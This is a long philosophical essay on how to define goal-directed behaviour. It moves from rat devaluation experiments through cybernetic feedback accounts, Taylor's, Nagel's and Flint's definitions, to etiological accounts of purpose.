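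The rats that had learned to dislike the food they worked for pressed the lever less than the others. Illness in general cannot explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. The rats also could not have discovered during the test that the lever delivered bad food, because it delivered nothing. They had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing the lever brings this food, and that this food is now bad.

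This is hard to explain if pressing is only a reaction to the sight of the lever, because the lever was absent during the treatment and nothing weakened that link. A follower of Hull could say that the illness had weakened the anticipatory reaction to that particular food, and that pressing partly depended on that reaction. But then the anticipatory reaction would serve as an expectation with a value attached, which is close to what Tolman had wanted.

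The test does not always give this result. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. The treatment made both groups dislike the food, but it reduced pressing only in the rats that had made 100 presses. The rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food.

Psychologists describe this as a change from goal-directed action to habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, define goal-directed actions as those that a person or animal plans and performs to achieve a desired outcome. These actions typically change when the value of the outcome changes. Habits form through repetition in a stable setting and save effort, but they can continue when their results are no longer wanted. Goal-directed and habitual presses look the same while the food is still good.

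That overtraining produces habits became a standard claim, but it has turned out to be less dependable than the test itself. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* cites animal studies that support Adams and one that failed to find the effect. Two further experiments on rats give an idea of how stubbornly goal-directed behaviour can survive:

- The researchers behind *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* reduced the value of a food by letting rats eat it freely for 30 minutes, and then gave them ten minutes in the test box without rewards. They had trained one group of rats once a day and another twice a day for ten days. The extra training did not produce habits.
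- In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed a lever for alcohol. Access to alcohol just before the test reduced pressing much more than access to sucrose did, both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. The average effect did not change reliably with training, although some individual rats became more sensitive to devaluation and others less.

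Results in people are no clearer. In the human task with symmetrical revaluation, longer training did not make people respond more habitually, although they reported that their responses felt more automatic. The researchers suggested that a measurable change might take weeks or months of repetition. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes three experiments that changed the effect of an action without changing the value of its outcome. Participants spent three days learning that a key press made a reward more likely. When pressing the key began to make the reward less likely, they reduced their pressing as much as people with less training did.

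Vázquez-Millán and colleagues argue that researchers will wrongly classify goal-directed actions as habits if a treatment does not devalue the outcome enough. Someone who still likes crisps after eating a bowl of them has a good reason to keep pressing a button for more. A fall in pressing after devaluation is good evidence that the outcome mattered, but if pressing does not fall, the experimenter has to check that the person or animal has stopped wanting the outcome before calling the behaviour a habit.

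### Wanting the outcome and knowing how to get it

Suppose two rats press a lever equally often and eat every pellet they earn, but one presses to get the food and the other presses out of habit. Watching them earn pellets will not show which is which. To tell them apart, experimenters make the food less valuable to the rats away from the lever, then return the lever without rewards. The rat that was pressing for the food should now press less than the other. Researchers who study language model agents now alter the agents' surroundings for much the same reason.

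The habit-bound rat also exposes a gap in Tolman's criteria. It learned to press the lever because pressing brought food, and it would eventually stop if the food stopped coming, so it is docile by any normal standard. But until then it keeps working for food it no longer wants. Perry's account had the same difficulty with the trained cat.

Sensitivity to value is not enough either, because a thermostat has something like it. If someone turns the dial down to 15 °C, the heating goes off at once, without further training. But the thermostat sends its "on" signal regardless of the signal's effect, as the mistaken connection to an air conditioner showed. The rats in the 1981 experiment had learned what pressing did, and they also pressed less once they disliked the result.

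## How did Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow define purpose by feedback?

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow defined purpose in terms of control by error, where the gap between a thing's present state and its goal governs what it does next. Their example of a machine with a purpose of its own was a torpedo that steers towards a ship. Because the torpedo follows a fixed rule and does not learn, it lacks the docility that Tolman required for purpose.

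Engineers had long used feedback control in devices such as steam-engine governors. As Pickering notes in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the new step was to apply the same analysis to machines, animals and people. This helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow studied an object only from outside, by relating its output to its input, and left its internal structure to what they called functional analysis. They counted as behaviour any change in the object that an outsider can detect. That includes a stone rolling downhill, so they needed a way to sort behaviour into kinds.

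### Active and purposeful behaviour

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow first divided behaviour into active and passive by the source of its energy. In active behaviour, the object itself supplies the energy, which it may have stored earlier. In passive behaviour, the energy comes from elsewhere. A thrown object gets its energy from the thrower, and a soaring bird only controls energy that stays outside it.

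The raindrop is presumably passive too, because gravity drives it all the way to the sea. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow looked for purpose only within active behaviour, so this rules the raindrop out, but for a reason that has little to do with goals. A vulture that soars towards a carcass, tilting its wings to stay on course, would also be passive and so ruled out. They could reply that the vulture's muscles power the tilting, but they gave soaring as an example of passive behaviour without mentioning the muscles.

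Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and purposeless, or random, if not. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A torpedo's goal, for instance, is to hit a ship.

Some people held that all machines are purposeful, since somebody designs each one for a purpose. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow disagreed, and gave these examples:

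- Designers make a roulette wheel precisely so that it does not aim at any result.
- A clock runs in an orderly way, but there is no final condition that it works towards. When it reaches noon it simply carries on.
- Someone can use a gun for a definite purpose, but can also fire it at random, and the gun works equally well either way. Hitting a target is therefore not intrinsic to how it works.
- A target-seeking torpedo is intrinsically purposeful. Engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for machines of this kind.

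Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did not mention the thermostat, which Perry had ranked below animals that learn. Wiener later used it as an ordinary example of feedback in *Cybernetics* (1948). A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 °C fits the 1943 definition of a goal a little awkwardly, because it never reaches a final condition either. Unlike the clock, though, it acts to bring the temperature back to 20 °C when the room drifts from it.

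### Correcting an error

In a broad sense, feedback means that some of a machine's output returns to it as input. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up the amplified sound and sends it back through the amplifier repeatedly until the system howls. This is positive feedback, which adds to the original signal.

Negative feedback counteracts an error. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of automatic control, illustrates it with a toilet cistern. After a flush, the float sinks and opens a valve. Water flows in and lifts the float, which closes the valve. Rosenblueth and colleagues used "feedback" only in this negative sense, and reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by it. They mentioned amplifiers as a case of positive feedback, although the engineer Harold Black had worked out a negative-feedback amplifier in 1927.

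Suppose a machine is steering towards a lamp and points 8 degrees too far to the right. At each step it measures its error, e, and turns back by k × e, where k is the strength of the correction. The new error is e − ke, or (1 − k)e. A negative error means the machine now points too far to the left.

| Strength of correction | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
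| k = 1.5 | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| k = 2 | 8 | −8 | 8 | −8 |
| k = 2.5 | 8 | −12 | 18 | −27 |
| k = −0.5 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 |

The error shrinks as long as k is between 0 and 2. When k is 2.5, the machine turns the right way every time but too far, so its error grows by half at each step. When k is −0.5, it turns away from the lamp, and its errors are the same size as with k = 2.5. To tell overcorrection from positive feedback, an observer would have to record which way the machine turned as well as how far off it was.

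In real machines, delay often causes the overshoot. A correction that arrives late can push the machine further in the direction it is already swinging. Rosenblueth and colleagues described this as feedback that becomes positive at certain frequencies because the machine does not damp its swings enough. Wiener warned that a badly designed thermostat could make a house's temperature oscillate violently in the same way.

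He also gave a general formula for simple systems. A motor multiplies its input by A, and another device subtracts λ times the motor's output from the original signal, X. The input that reaches the motor is therefore

Y = X − λAY

which makes its output, AY, equal to AX / (1 + λA). To take invented values, if A is 1,000 and λ is 0.1, the output is about 9.90 times X. If wear halves A to 500, the output is still about 9.80 times X. The result hardly depends on the condition of the motor, which is much of the reason why engineers like negative feedback. But A varies with how fast the signal oscillates. If delay reverses the motor's response at some frequency, A is negative there, and when λA equals −1 the formula divides by zero. The machine can then keep oscillating without any signal at all.

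### The patient with the glass of water

Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any illness makes people overshoot like this when they try to pick something up. According to Wiener, Rosenblueth answered at once that a well-known condition called purpose tremor does, and that it is often associated with injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

The 1943 paper describes a patient with a disorder of the cerebellum who shows no obvious problem at rest. But when he tries to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely from side to side as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. His successive errors resemble the series 8, −12, 18, −27. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

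Wiener compared this patient with one who has too little feedback. Late-stage syphilis has damaged the second man's spinal cord, so his brain no longer receives signals about position from his joints, muscles and the soles of his feet. He watches his legs as he walks, and falls if blindfolded. Both men have healthy muscles, but the first cannot scale his corrections properly and the second lacks the information to make them.

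Wiener took the tremor as significant confirmation that at least some voluntary action works by feedback. It does support this, because he and Bigelow worked out what the fault should look like before they knew the illness existed. But a similar pattern of swings is weak evidence about what the cerebellum does.

### Prediction and the war

Some systems with feedback, such as an amoeba following a source, respond only to where their target is now. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Rosenblueth and colleagues called this first-order prediction, because the cat has to foresee only the mouse's path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target makes a second-order prediction, about the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow requires prediction of a still higher order.

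Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow thought that prediction requires information about time and about at least one direction in space. A bloodhound on a trail therefore doesn't predict, because it can judge only distance from the strength of a smell. They guessed, without offering an experiment as support, that the nervous systems of rats and dogs do not allow third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this may be part of what separates humans from other mammals.

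The interest in prediction came from anti-aircraft work. Galison explains in an interview, *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), that a shell could take 20 seconds to reach a plane, so gunners had to aim at where the plane would be by then. Wiener and Bigelow began work on a predictor under a government contract of December 1940, and came to treat both pilot and gunner as servomechanisms seen from outside. Mindell (1996) recounts in *Datum for its Own Annihilation* that sharp turns made their first design oscillate violently, and that they then turned to statistics of the plane's past path. In *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, Malapi-Nelson (2015) quotes a supervisor who found the new version "positively uncanny" at predicting one second ahead. But it never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, and it was only marginally better than a far simpler rival. The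 project ended in January 1943, the month the paper on purpose appeared. Mindell attributes the paper's philosophical tone and biological examples partly to wartime secrecy.

### Teleology without a future cause

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow blamed teleology's poor reputation mainly on the idea that a cause could come after its effect. When scientists rejected that idea, they also stopped taking purpose seriously. To remedy this, the three defined teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

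On this definition, the torpedo turns left because it is receiving a signal that the ship is to its left. This explains the turn even if the torpedo never hits the ship. Teleology is also compatible with determinism. A clock and a torpedo can both follow deterministic laws, though only the torpedo's behaviour is teleological.

*The Engineering of Purpose* credits the three men with explaining purpose by present causes that act in a circle. That is closer to Wiener's 1948 account, in which activity runs from the nervous system to the muscles and back through the senses. In 1943 they declined to discuss causality and called purposefulness "quite independent" of it. This is hard to accept, because saying that an error controls behaviour is already a claim about causes. Their answer to the old worry works only if the present error helps to cause the next movement.

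They also wrote of "signals from the goal". They defined a goal as a final condition, so the torpedo's goal is hitting the ship, and a collision that has not happened yet cannot send signals. The signals come from the ship, so the phrase makes sense only if "goal" sometimes means the ship. Readers who miss this change of meaning may think that the future is acting on the present.

### Is purpose an interpretation or a fact?

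The phrase "may be interpreted" doesn't specify who interprets the behaviour or what would make an interpretation wrong. The philosopher Richard Taylor later complained that it excluded nothing. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but wanted to keep the concept because they found it useful.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defended the concept of purpose by appealing to voluntary action. When we decide to drink, we choose to bring the glass to our mouth, and the movement follows automatically without our choosing which muscles to contract or in what order. They concluded that the purpose of a voluntary act is "a physiological fact" and not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. They thought physiologists had largely failed to explain voluntary movement because stimulating the motor areas of the brain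 sets off the pathways to the muscles but not a purpose.

These claims are hard to reconcile. If purpose is a physiological fact, an observer's interpretation can be wrong, so something other than that interpretation must determine whether an act has a purpose. For voluntary acts, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow relied on our awareness of our own activity. But their method is supposed to consider only input and output, and nobody looks for such awareness in a torpedo.

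Perhaps Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow meant that voluntary action gives us the concept of purpose, which we then extend to other things. They would still need a reason to extend it to the torpedo and not to the gun. They said that the torpedo's purpose is intrinsic. Opening the torpedo and finding the target-seeking mechanism could confirm this, but that would be functional analysis. An observer who wants to study only its behaviour can move the ship and see whether the torpedo turns.

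Feedback makes this test possible because an observer can change the error, but it does not remove interpretation altogether. Near the end of the paper, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow define the error as the difference between the object's present state and the final state "interpreted as the purpose", so someone still has to decide which final state that is before there is any error to measure.

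### Can there be purpose without feedback?

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Yet in the same paper they described purposeful behaviour without it, such as a frog striking at a fly. The strike is so quick that a nerve impulse from the frog's eye would probably not reach its muscles in time to correct the movement.

They may have meant that the frog needs a signal from the fly before the strike, though not during it, and it does have to see the fly first. But seeing the fly is only input. Feedback, as they defined it, means that the remaining error controls the movement.

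Over a longer stretch of behaviour, a frog that misses, looks again and makes a better strike is correcting an error from one attempt to the next. Likewise, a language model agent may write a whole program before running it, then read the error messages and revise. Whether the behaviour includes feedback therefore depends on where the observer takes it to begin and end. Kuo made a similar complaint about maze experiments.

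That doesn't help with their other example, a machine that cannot detect light but that someone sets to hit a glowing object. The person who aimed the machine saw the light, and the machine just carries out the aim. It is hard to see how the machine differs from the gun, which they had said has no intrinsic purpose.

The thrown stone raises a similar problem. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow classed prediction as a kind of feedback behaviour, but a thrower cannot correct a stone in flight, nor can a gunner correct an ordinary shell. In such cases people need to predict well because they cannot correct the error later. Rosenblueth and colleagues acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary and that many others were possible. Their scheme would have been better if it had let prediction occur either with feedback, as in the cat's chase, or without it, as in the throw.

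## Which cases break the feedback definition, and can it be repaired?

Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if it is directed at a final condition, and teleological if negative feedback also controls it. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), Richard Taylor objected to nearly every term in this scheme and argued that the definitions covered far too much.

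One of Taylor's minor objections was that a motionless object would be "behaving" if other things moved around it, since the 1943 paper described behaviour as an object's change relative to its surroundings. This is odd but harmless, because the important distinctions come later in the scheme.

Taylor's objection to the definition of a goal was more damaging. The definition relied on a correlation between the object and something else, but the paper never explained "correlation", and Taylor took it to mean any mutual relationship. But everything that stops ends up in some relationship to other things. Rózsahegyi's Hungarian article on goals in cybernetics, *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról* (1969), gives the example of a wall clock that stops at eleven. Its hands have reached a final position, but nobody thinks the clock was working towards eleven o'clock. Rosenblueth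 and colleagues also denied that clocks have goals, but their definition doesn't explain why this one has none.

Taylor also described a torpedo that a ship pulls by a cable attached to its nose. If a wave knocks the torpedo to the left, the cable pulls it back to the right, and it eventually reaches the ship. Taylor understood negative feedback to mean that an object's behaviour has effects that act back on the object and oppose that behaviour. On that reading, the cable provides feedback.

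The 1943 scheme can exclude this torpedo because the ship supplies the energy, which makes the torpedo's behaviour passive. But suppose the torpedo carries a battery and a winch, and reels itself in along the cable. Its behaviour is now active, and the cable still corrects its course. The best reply is that the winch turns the same way whether or not the torpedo is on course, so no error controls the motor. That seems right, but an observer who recorded only the torpedo's track would not know whether an error controlled the motor.

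### The car that follows a man

In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. They dismissed some of his points as merely verbal. Their main example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* reproduces, was a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and mechanical controls steered it instead of a human driver.

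They also argued that a designer's intentions do not determine a machine's goal. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, cites their example of a weapon organised to kill innocent people, although its designer never meant it to.

The car example works well against anyone who thinks that only a human driver could give us evidence of purpose. If the man jumps behind a tree and the car swerves after him, we have the same evidence whether or not someone is driving. But Rosenblueth and Wiener simply stated that the purpose was clear. A driver who happened to be going to the same village would also follow the man down a narrow lane, and one who wanted to return his wallet would follow him off the road. To rule out the first driver, we need to know what the car would do if the man went somewhere else, and to rule out the second, we need to see what happens when the car catches up.

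In a rejoinder that year, Taylor granted that the reply had clarified his opponents' position, and that they were right to complain that he had offered no account of his own. He now proposed that purposive behaviour involves a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about. He also pointed out that Perry had examined much the same thesis more than thirty years earlier, with thermostats and steam-engine governors as examples.

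Taylor's proposal deals easily with the driver who has the wallet, because that driver and the murderous one want different things. But he used "belief" very broadly. If a chair collapses under a man, Taylor thought we could say the man had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. It is then hard to see why we couldn't also say that a torpedo steering towards a decoy believed the decoy was a ship. Taylor would need some reason beyond behaviour to reserve beliefs for people and animals.

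Taylor made a stronger point when he noted that people need not watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do. Everyone else has to infer it, so a theory of what observers can learn still needs an account of which behaviour counts as evidence. Taylor was right about the wording of the 1943 definition, but he did not show that a better behavioural definition was impossible.

### Missing keys and the cat at the mousehole

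The philosopher Israel Scheffler later raised two difficulties that are harder to fix by rewording. Rózsahegyi explains that the first arises because, if behaviour is guided by signals from the goal, as the 1943 paper held, the goal must be an object that exists during the behaviour, such as the rabbit a mechanical dog chases.

People and animals often look for things that are not there. Suppose someone searches every coat pocket for car keys that are still in the front door. The keys send no signal to the person, yet the search is clearly purposeful. Each empty pocket could be called feedback, because it makes the person try the next one. But an empty pocket counts as an error only because the person wants the keys, and nothing in the pocket determines what the person wants.

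Rózsahegyi preferred to treat the goal as a relation between the machine and an object. Rosenblueth and Wiener had said that one machine might seek light and another avoid it, so naming the light does not tell us what either machine is doing. Rózsahegyi thought we could not fully explain why a machine aims at one relation rather than the other without mentioning the people who built it. Tugby explains that defenders of behavioural definitions want to avoid mentioning the builders because that would explain the machine's goal by the designer's intention, which is itself a goal.

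Scheffler's second difficulty is that the same behaviour can fit several goals. Suppose a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. We would normally say it is after a mouse, but it would also crouch if it were waiting for a bird. If it had caught something, the catch would at least have been evidence of its goal.

The obvious remedy for both difficulties is to consider what would have happened in other circumstances. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it. If the keys had been in the third pocket, the search would have stopped there. Tugby traces this suggestion to the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, among others.

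Considering what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared helps, but not enough. The cat would probably have chased a bird too, so the fact that it would have chased a mouse does not show that it is waiting for one. And if a dog nearby would have driven the cat away at the first squeak, the cat would not have chased the mouse, even though it is waiting for one. We could add "unless something interferes", but we would then have to define interference without just saying "whatever keeps the cat from its goal".

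Tugby concludes that the most obvious definitions of this kind either have counterexamples or become empty, and compares them with attempts to define dispositions such as fragility. A glass packed in foam is fragile even though it would not break if dropped. He therefore explores the idea that having a goal is a real property of a system, perhaps a kind of power, that we cannot define in other terms. Even if he is right, we can still test whether a system has a goal, just as engineers test a glass for fragility by taking it out of the foam and dropping it.

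### Testing a range of conditions

Around the middle of the century, several philosophers and scientists worked out definitions that cover a whole range of conditions instead of a single run. The British philosopher Richard Braithwaite's is the easiest to state formally. Take a system in a starting state e, and let f stand for everything outside it that affects what it does. Suppose that e and f together determine what happens. For an outcome G, define

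φ = the set of all conditions f under which the system, starting from e, reaches G

Braithwaite called φ, the set of conditions under which the system would reach G, the variancy. The behaviour is plastic with respect to G if φ has more than one member. Let ψ be the set of conditions that we think might occur. If every member of ψ is also in φ, we can predict that the system will reach G without knowing which of those conditions it will meet or what route it will take. This explains why "the rat will get to the food" can be a safer prediction than any description of the rat's movements.

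The definition leaves open how the system does this. Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* even uses plasticity to define a kind of teleology that most physicalists would deny exists.

Braithwaite's account works poorly for systems that always fail. If the patient with purpose tremor cannot get the glass to his mouth under any conditions, φ is empty, yet he is plainly trying to drink. The feedback definition fits his case better, since an error still controls his movements.

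The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff used "directive correlation" to describe how a response comes to match its circumstances. Suppose a torpedo is chasing a ship, and the ship turns. The turn affects where the ship will be a minute later and, through the signal the torpedo receives, which way the torpedo steers. To hit the ship, the torpedo has to go left if the ship goes left and right if it goes right. Sommerhoff called a response directively correlated with a circumstance if both depend on an earlier event, and if different versions of that event would produce different pairs of response and circumstance that each lead to the same outcome (here, a hit), while mismatched pairs would not.

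This definition does not require feedback, so it covers the frog that strikes too quickly to correct its aim. The fly's earlier movement affects both the strike and where the fly is when the tongue arrives. The definition also covers a gunner who aims at where a plane will be.

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with persistence. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, explains that Nagel calls a system persistent if, within limits, it adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from its goal. For example, a mammal's blood stays about 90 per cent water. When the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it. Together, these changes restore the level.

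### Why the marble is the hard case

A marble in a bowl also shows plasticity and persistence. In the table, as before, the thermostat is set to 20 °C and its heating can raise the temperature by up to 5 degrees. The rim of the bowl is 10 centimetres from the centre.

| System | Outcome G | Some conditions in φ | A condition outside φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room at 20 °C after an hour | Someone opens a window (−3 degrees) or uses the oven (+2 degrees) | A freezing gale (−8 degrees) |
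| Marble | At rest at the bottom | Someone moves the marble 2, 5 or 9 centimetres in any direction | Someone moves it 12 centimetres, over the rim |

Both systems are plastic by Braithwaite's definition. They are also persistent, since each returns to its usual state after any disturbance that isn't too large. But hardly anyone thinks the marble has the goal of reaching the bottom.

The marble also resembles a simple feedback controller mathematically, which makes the problem worse. If the inside of the bowl curves like part of a sphere with a radius of 20 centimetres, gravity pulls the marble back with a force of about a tenth of its weight when it is 2 centimetres from the centre, and about a fifth when it is 4 centimetres away. For small distances, the pull is roughly proportional to the marble's distance from the bottom, just as a simple feedback controller's correction is proportional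 to its error. A marble that rocks to rest might turn back 8 centimetres to the right of the bottom, then 4 to the left, 2 to the right and 1 to the left. A machine that steers towards a lamp and overcorrects can produce the same series of errors.

Nagel refused to accept that marbles have goals, because nearly every process that settles down would then have one, and the concept would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that a faulty system would get the wrong goal. If a thermostat's contacts have stuck open, its room will keep returning to the temperature outdoors, but we want to say that the thermostat is failing at its goal, not that its goal is now the outdoor temperature.

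Another option is that the difference lies in us, because we care about the temperature of a room and not about where a marble ends up. Bedau has good arguments against this. There are probably organisms that nobody will ever discover, and they have goals even though nobody takes an interest in them. And the marble does not acquire a goal if someone bets money on it reaching the bottom.

### Nagel's attempt to exclude it

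Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring that the variables in a goal-directed system be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The marble seems to fail this test because its weight, its position and the shape of the bowl determine how strongly gravity pulls it back.

Nagel contrasted such cases with the governor James Watt designed for the steam engine, in which two spinning arms spread apart as the engine speeds up, which reduces the flow of steam. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, the engine can run at any speed whatever the angle of the arms. Similarly, if someone cuts the wire between a thermostat and its furnace, the room can be at any temperature whether the furnace is on or off.

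It is less clear exactly which variables have to be independent. Bedau considers five versions of the condition and finds a counterexample to each:

| What the condition requires | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band that changes length with the temperature passes, but has no goal |
| At least two independent forces restore the state | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes, because gravity and magnetism both restore it |
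| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the blood and not to the other |
| The disturbance is independent of the restoring force | Most goal-directed systems fail, because they have to match their response to the disturbance |
| The disturbance is independent of the restoring force, apart from the match that the system itself brings about | The marble passes, because nothing pulls it back after someone shatters the bowl |

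Nagel proposed the condition in the last row in reply to criticism from Woodfield, and it is the closest to what the governor example suggests. Bedau's counterexample to it is not quite conclusive, because Nagel could say that it does not involve the kind of independence he meant. The arms of a disconnected governor can take any angle, but once the bowl is shattered, no force pulls the marble back, wherever it is, so the force does not vary independently of anything.

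A door with a spring that pulls it shut is harder for Nagel to exclude. The spring pulls harder the wider the door is open. Someone who unhooks the spring can stretch it to any length with the door at any angle, so the spring's length and the door's angle are independent in the way Nagel described. The door closes from any starting angle and closes again if someone pushes it open. It therefore meets all of Nagel's requirements, but it is no more plausible that the door itself aims to be shut than that the marble aims to be at the bottom of its bowl.

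Perry's older requirement, that a system have its own store of energy, works better here. The spring returns some of the energy a person used to open the door, and the marble gets its energy from whoever pushed it up the side. But an open window doesn't supply the heat that warms the room again. An observer could check this by measuring how much energy the disturbance adds and how much the response uses.

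Even so, this boundary is not sharp. One kind of heating cable, used to stop pipes from freezing, has a core that conducts less electricity as it warms up, so the cable gives off more heat when it is cold. Under Nagel's test it would belong with the marble, because it has no separate sensor or switch to disconnect and its temperature settles because of how its material behaves, much as the marble settles because of gravity. But electricity drives the response, as in a heated room, so under Perry's test the cable would belong with the thermostat. The energy test also depends on where we draw the edge of the system. A toilet cistern refills itself with water under pressure from the mains, so whether it uses its own energy depends on whether we count the mains as part of it.

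### Later definitions by convergence

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* counts the marble as an optimizing system. It defines such a system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even when disturbed along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies, with the valley as its basin and the lowest point as its target.

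One of Flint's examples is a short computer program that finds the square root of two by improving an initial guess. If someone overwrites the current guess while the program is running, it carries on from the new number and still arrives at about 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Another example is a team building a house, who will replace a wall that someone knocks down overnight.

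Flint's definition excludes some systems because they don't recover from disturbances, although Nagel worried that a concept this broad would cover nearly everything. If someone moves one of the balls bouncing around a billiard table, the balls will come to rest in different places. If someone nudges a satellite, it stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap keeps the water in, but it will not bring back a molecule that has got out.

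Weiss's raindrop, however, counts as an optimizing system if all the land drains into the sea. The drop later evaporates, but the essay suggests that we could judge a system by what it does up to a chosen time. That choice is open to Kuo's complaint that the experimenter decides where the rat's behaviour ends. A program that solved an equation in a single step would not count as an optimizing system, because nobody could interfere with it halfway and watch it recover.

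Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball rolling down into a valley will stop if someone puts a barrier in its way, but a capable robot with the task of getting the ball to the bottom will lift the ball over it. The system with the robot can cope with more kinds of disturbance, so it is a stronger optimizing system. It is also more fragile in one respect, because a tiny change to the robot's memory could disable it.

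A tiny change could make the robot push the ball to the highest point instead. *The ground of optimization* calls this retargetability. A system is retargetable to the extent that a very small change can give it a different target that it reaches equally well. Retargetability distinguishes the thermostat from the marble better than Nagel's condition does. Turning the dial slightly changes the thermostat's target from 20 to 15 °C, but making the marble settle somewhere quite different requires tilting or reshaping the bowl. A language model agent is even easier to retarget, since changing a few words of its instructions can give it a different task.

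But retargetability is not the same as having a goal. Nagel treated the regulation of water in a mammal's blood as a standard case of goal-directedness, yet nobody can reset the level with a small adjustment. The essay ranks trees between the robot and the ball for retargetability, because changing the shape of a tree's leaves would mean altering the DNA in all its cells.

Some recent work on living things also uses the idea of an attractor, the mathematical term for a state that a system tends towards, but adds further requirements. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe goals as temporary attractors in the interplay between an organism's senses and its movements. They require three things of goal-directed behaviour:

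- The system has to initiate an action in relation to a goal.
- While acting, it has to compensate for disturbances or switch to another strategy.
- It has to end the action in a meaningful way, by registering success and moving on, by persisting because it has not succeeded, or by giving up coherently.

The marble does not meet these requirements. It moves only when something else moves it, and it stops because friction has used up its energy, not because it has registered that it is at the bottom. A rat that reaches the food eats it and then does something else. The thermostat is an awkward case, because it switches the heating off when the room is warm enough but then has nothing else to do.

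These conditions would be circular if "in relation to a goal" were left unexplained. Barandiaran and Rama try to avoid this by connecting each goal to how the organism maintains its own patterns of sensing and moving. On that view the marble has no goal because it has no such patterns to maintain, but the same reasoning seems to rule out a goal for the torpedo, which destroys itself when it succeeds.

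Bedau concludes from the failure of Nagel's conditions that definitions of this kind go wrong because they try to describe goals without reference to value. Including value would help to separate the mammal from the marble, since the mammal would die if its blood lost too much water, while the marble is no better off at the bottom of a bowl than anywhere else. The idea is harder to apply to the torpedo, unless what matters is the good of the people who launched it. An observer who has only a record of behaviour would also have to work out what is good for the system.

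## Does a goal depend on how the behaviour came about?

On an etiological account of goals, a behaviour's goal depends on why the behaviour came to exist, so two systems that behave identically could have different goals, or one could have a goal and the other none. A marble released at the rim of a bowl rolls to the bottom, but not because rolling takes it there, since it would set off in the same way if the bowl had a hole in the bottom. A trained rat seems different, because it turns left towards its food at least partly as a result of left turns having led to food, and the etiological account starts from this difference.

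### Acting because of what the act tends to do

In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued that purposive behaviour would follow laws of a special form. (He is not the Richard Taylor who criticised the feedback definition.) An ordinary law might be that a rat turns left whenever it sees a white card. A teleological law has this form:

B occurs whenever the state of the system and its surroundings is such that B is required for G

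Here B is a piece of behaviour and G is the goal. If the food is down the left alley, the situation requires the rat to turn left, but if someone blocks that alley, it requires something else. What the situation requires depends on where the rat, the walls and the food are now, so the law does not let the future act on the present. Charles Taylor thought it was an empirical question whether behaviour follows such laws or mechanical laws explain it better, and he judged that there was not yet enough evidence to decide.

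"Required" is too strong, though. If two alleys lead to the food equally well, the rat does not need to take either one in particular, but it is still after the food. The American philosopher Larry Wright relaxed the condition in the 1970s. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, credits both men with the resulting formula, on which B occurs for the sake of G if and only if

1. B tends to bring about G, and
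2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The second clause is close to Perry's requirement that an act occur because of its result. The raindrop may satisfy the first clause but not the second, since it would fall from the leaf even if the sea had dried up.

The word "tends" allows for failure, so a torpedo that misses was still aiming at the ship. It works less well for impossible goals. Someone who spends years on a perpetual motion machine is trying to build one, but nothing they do tends to produce one.

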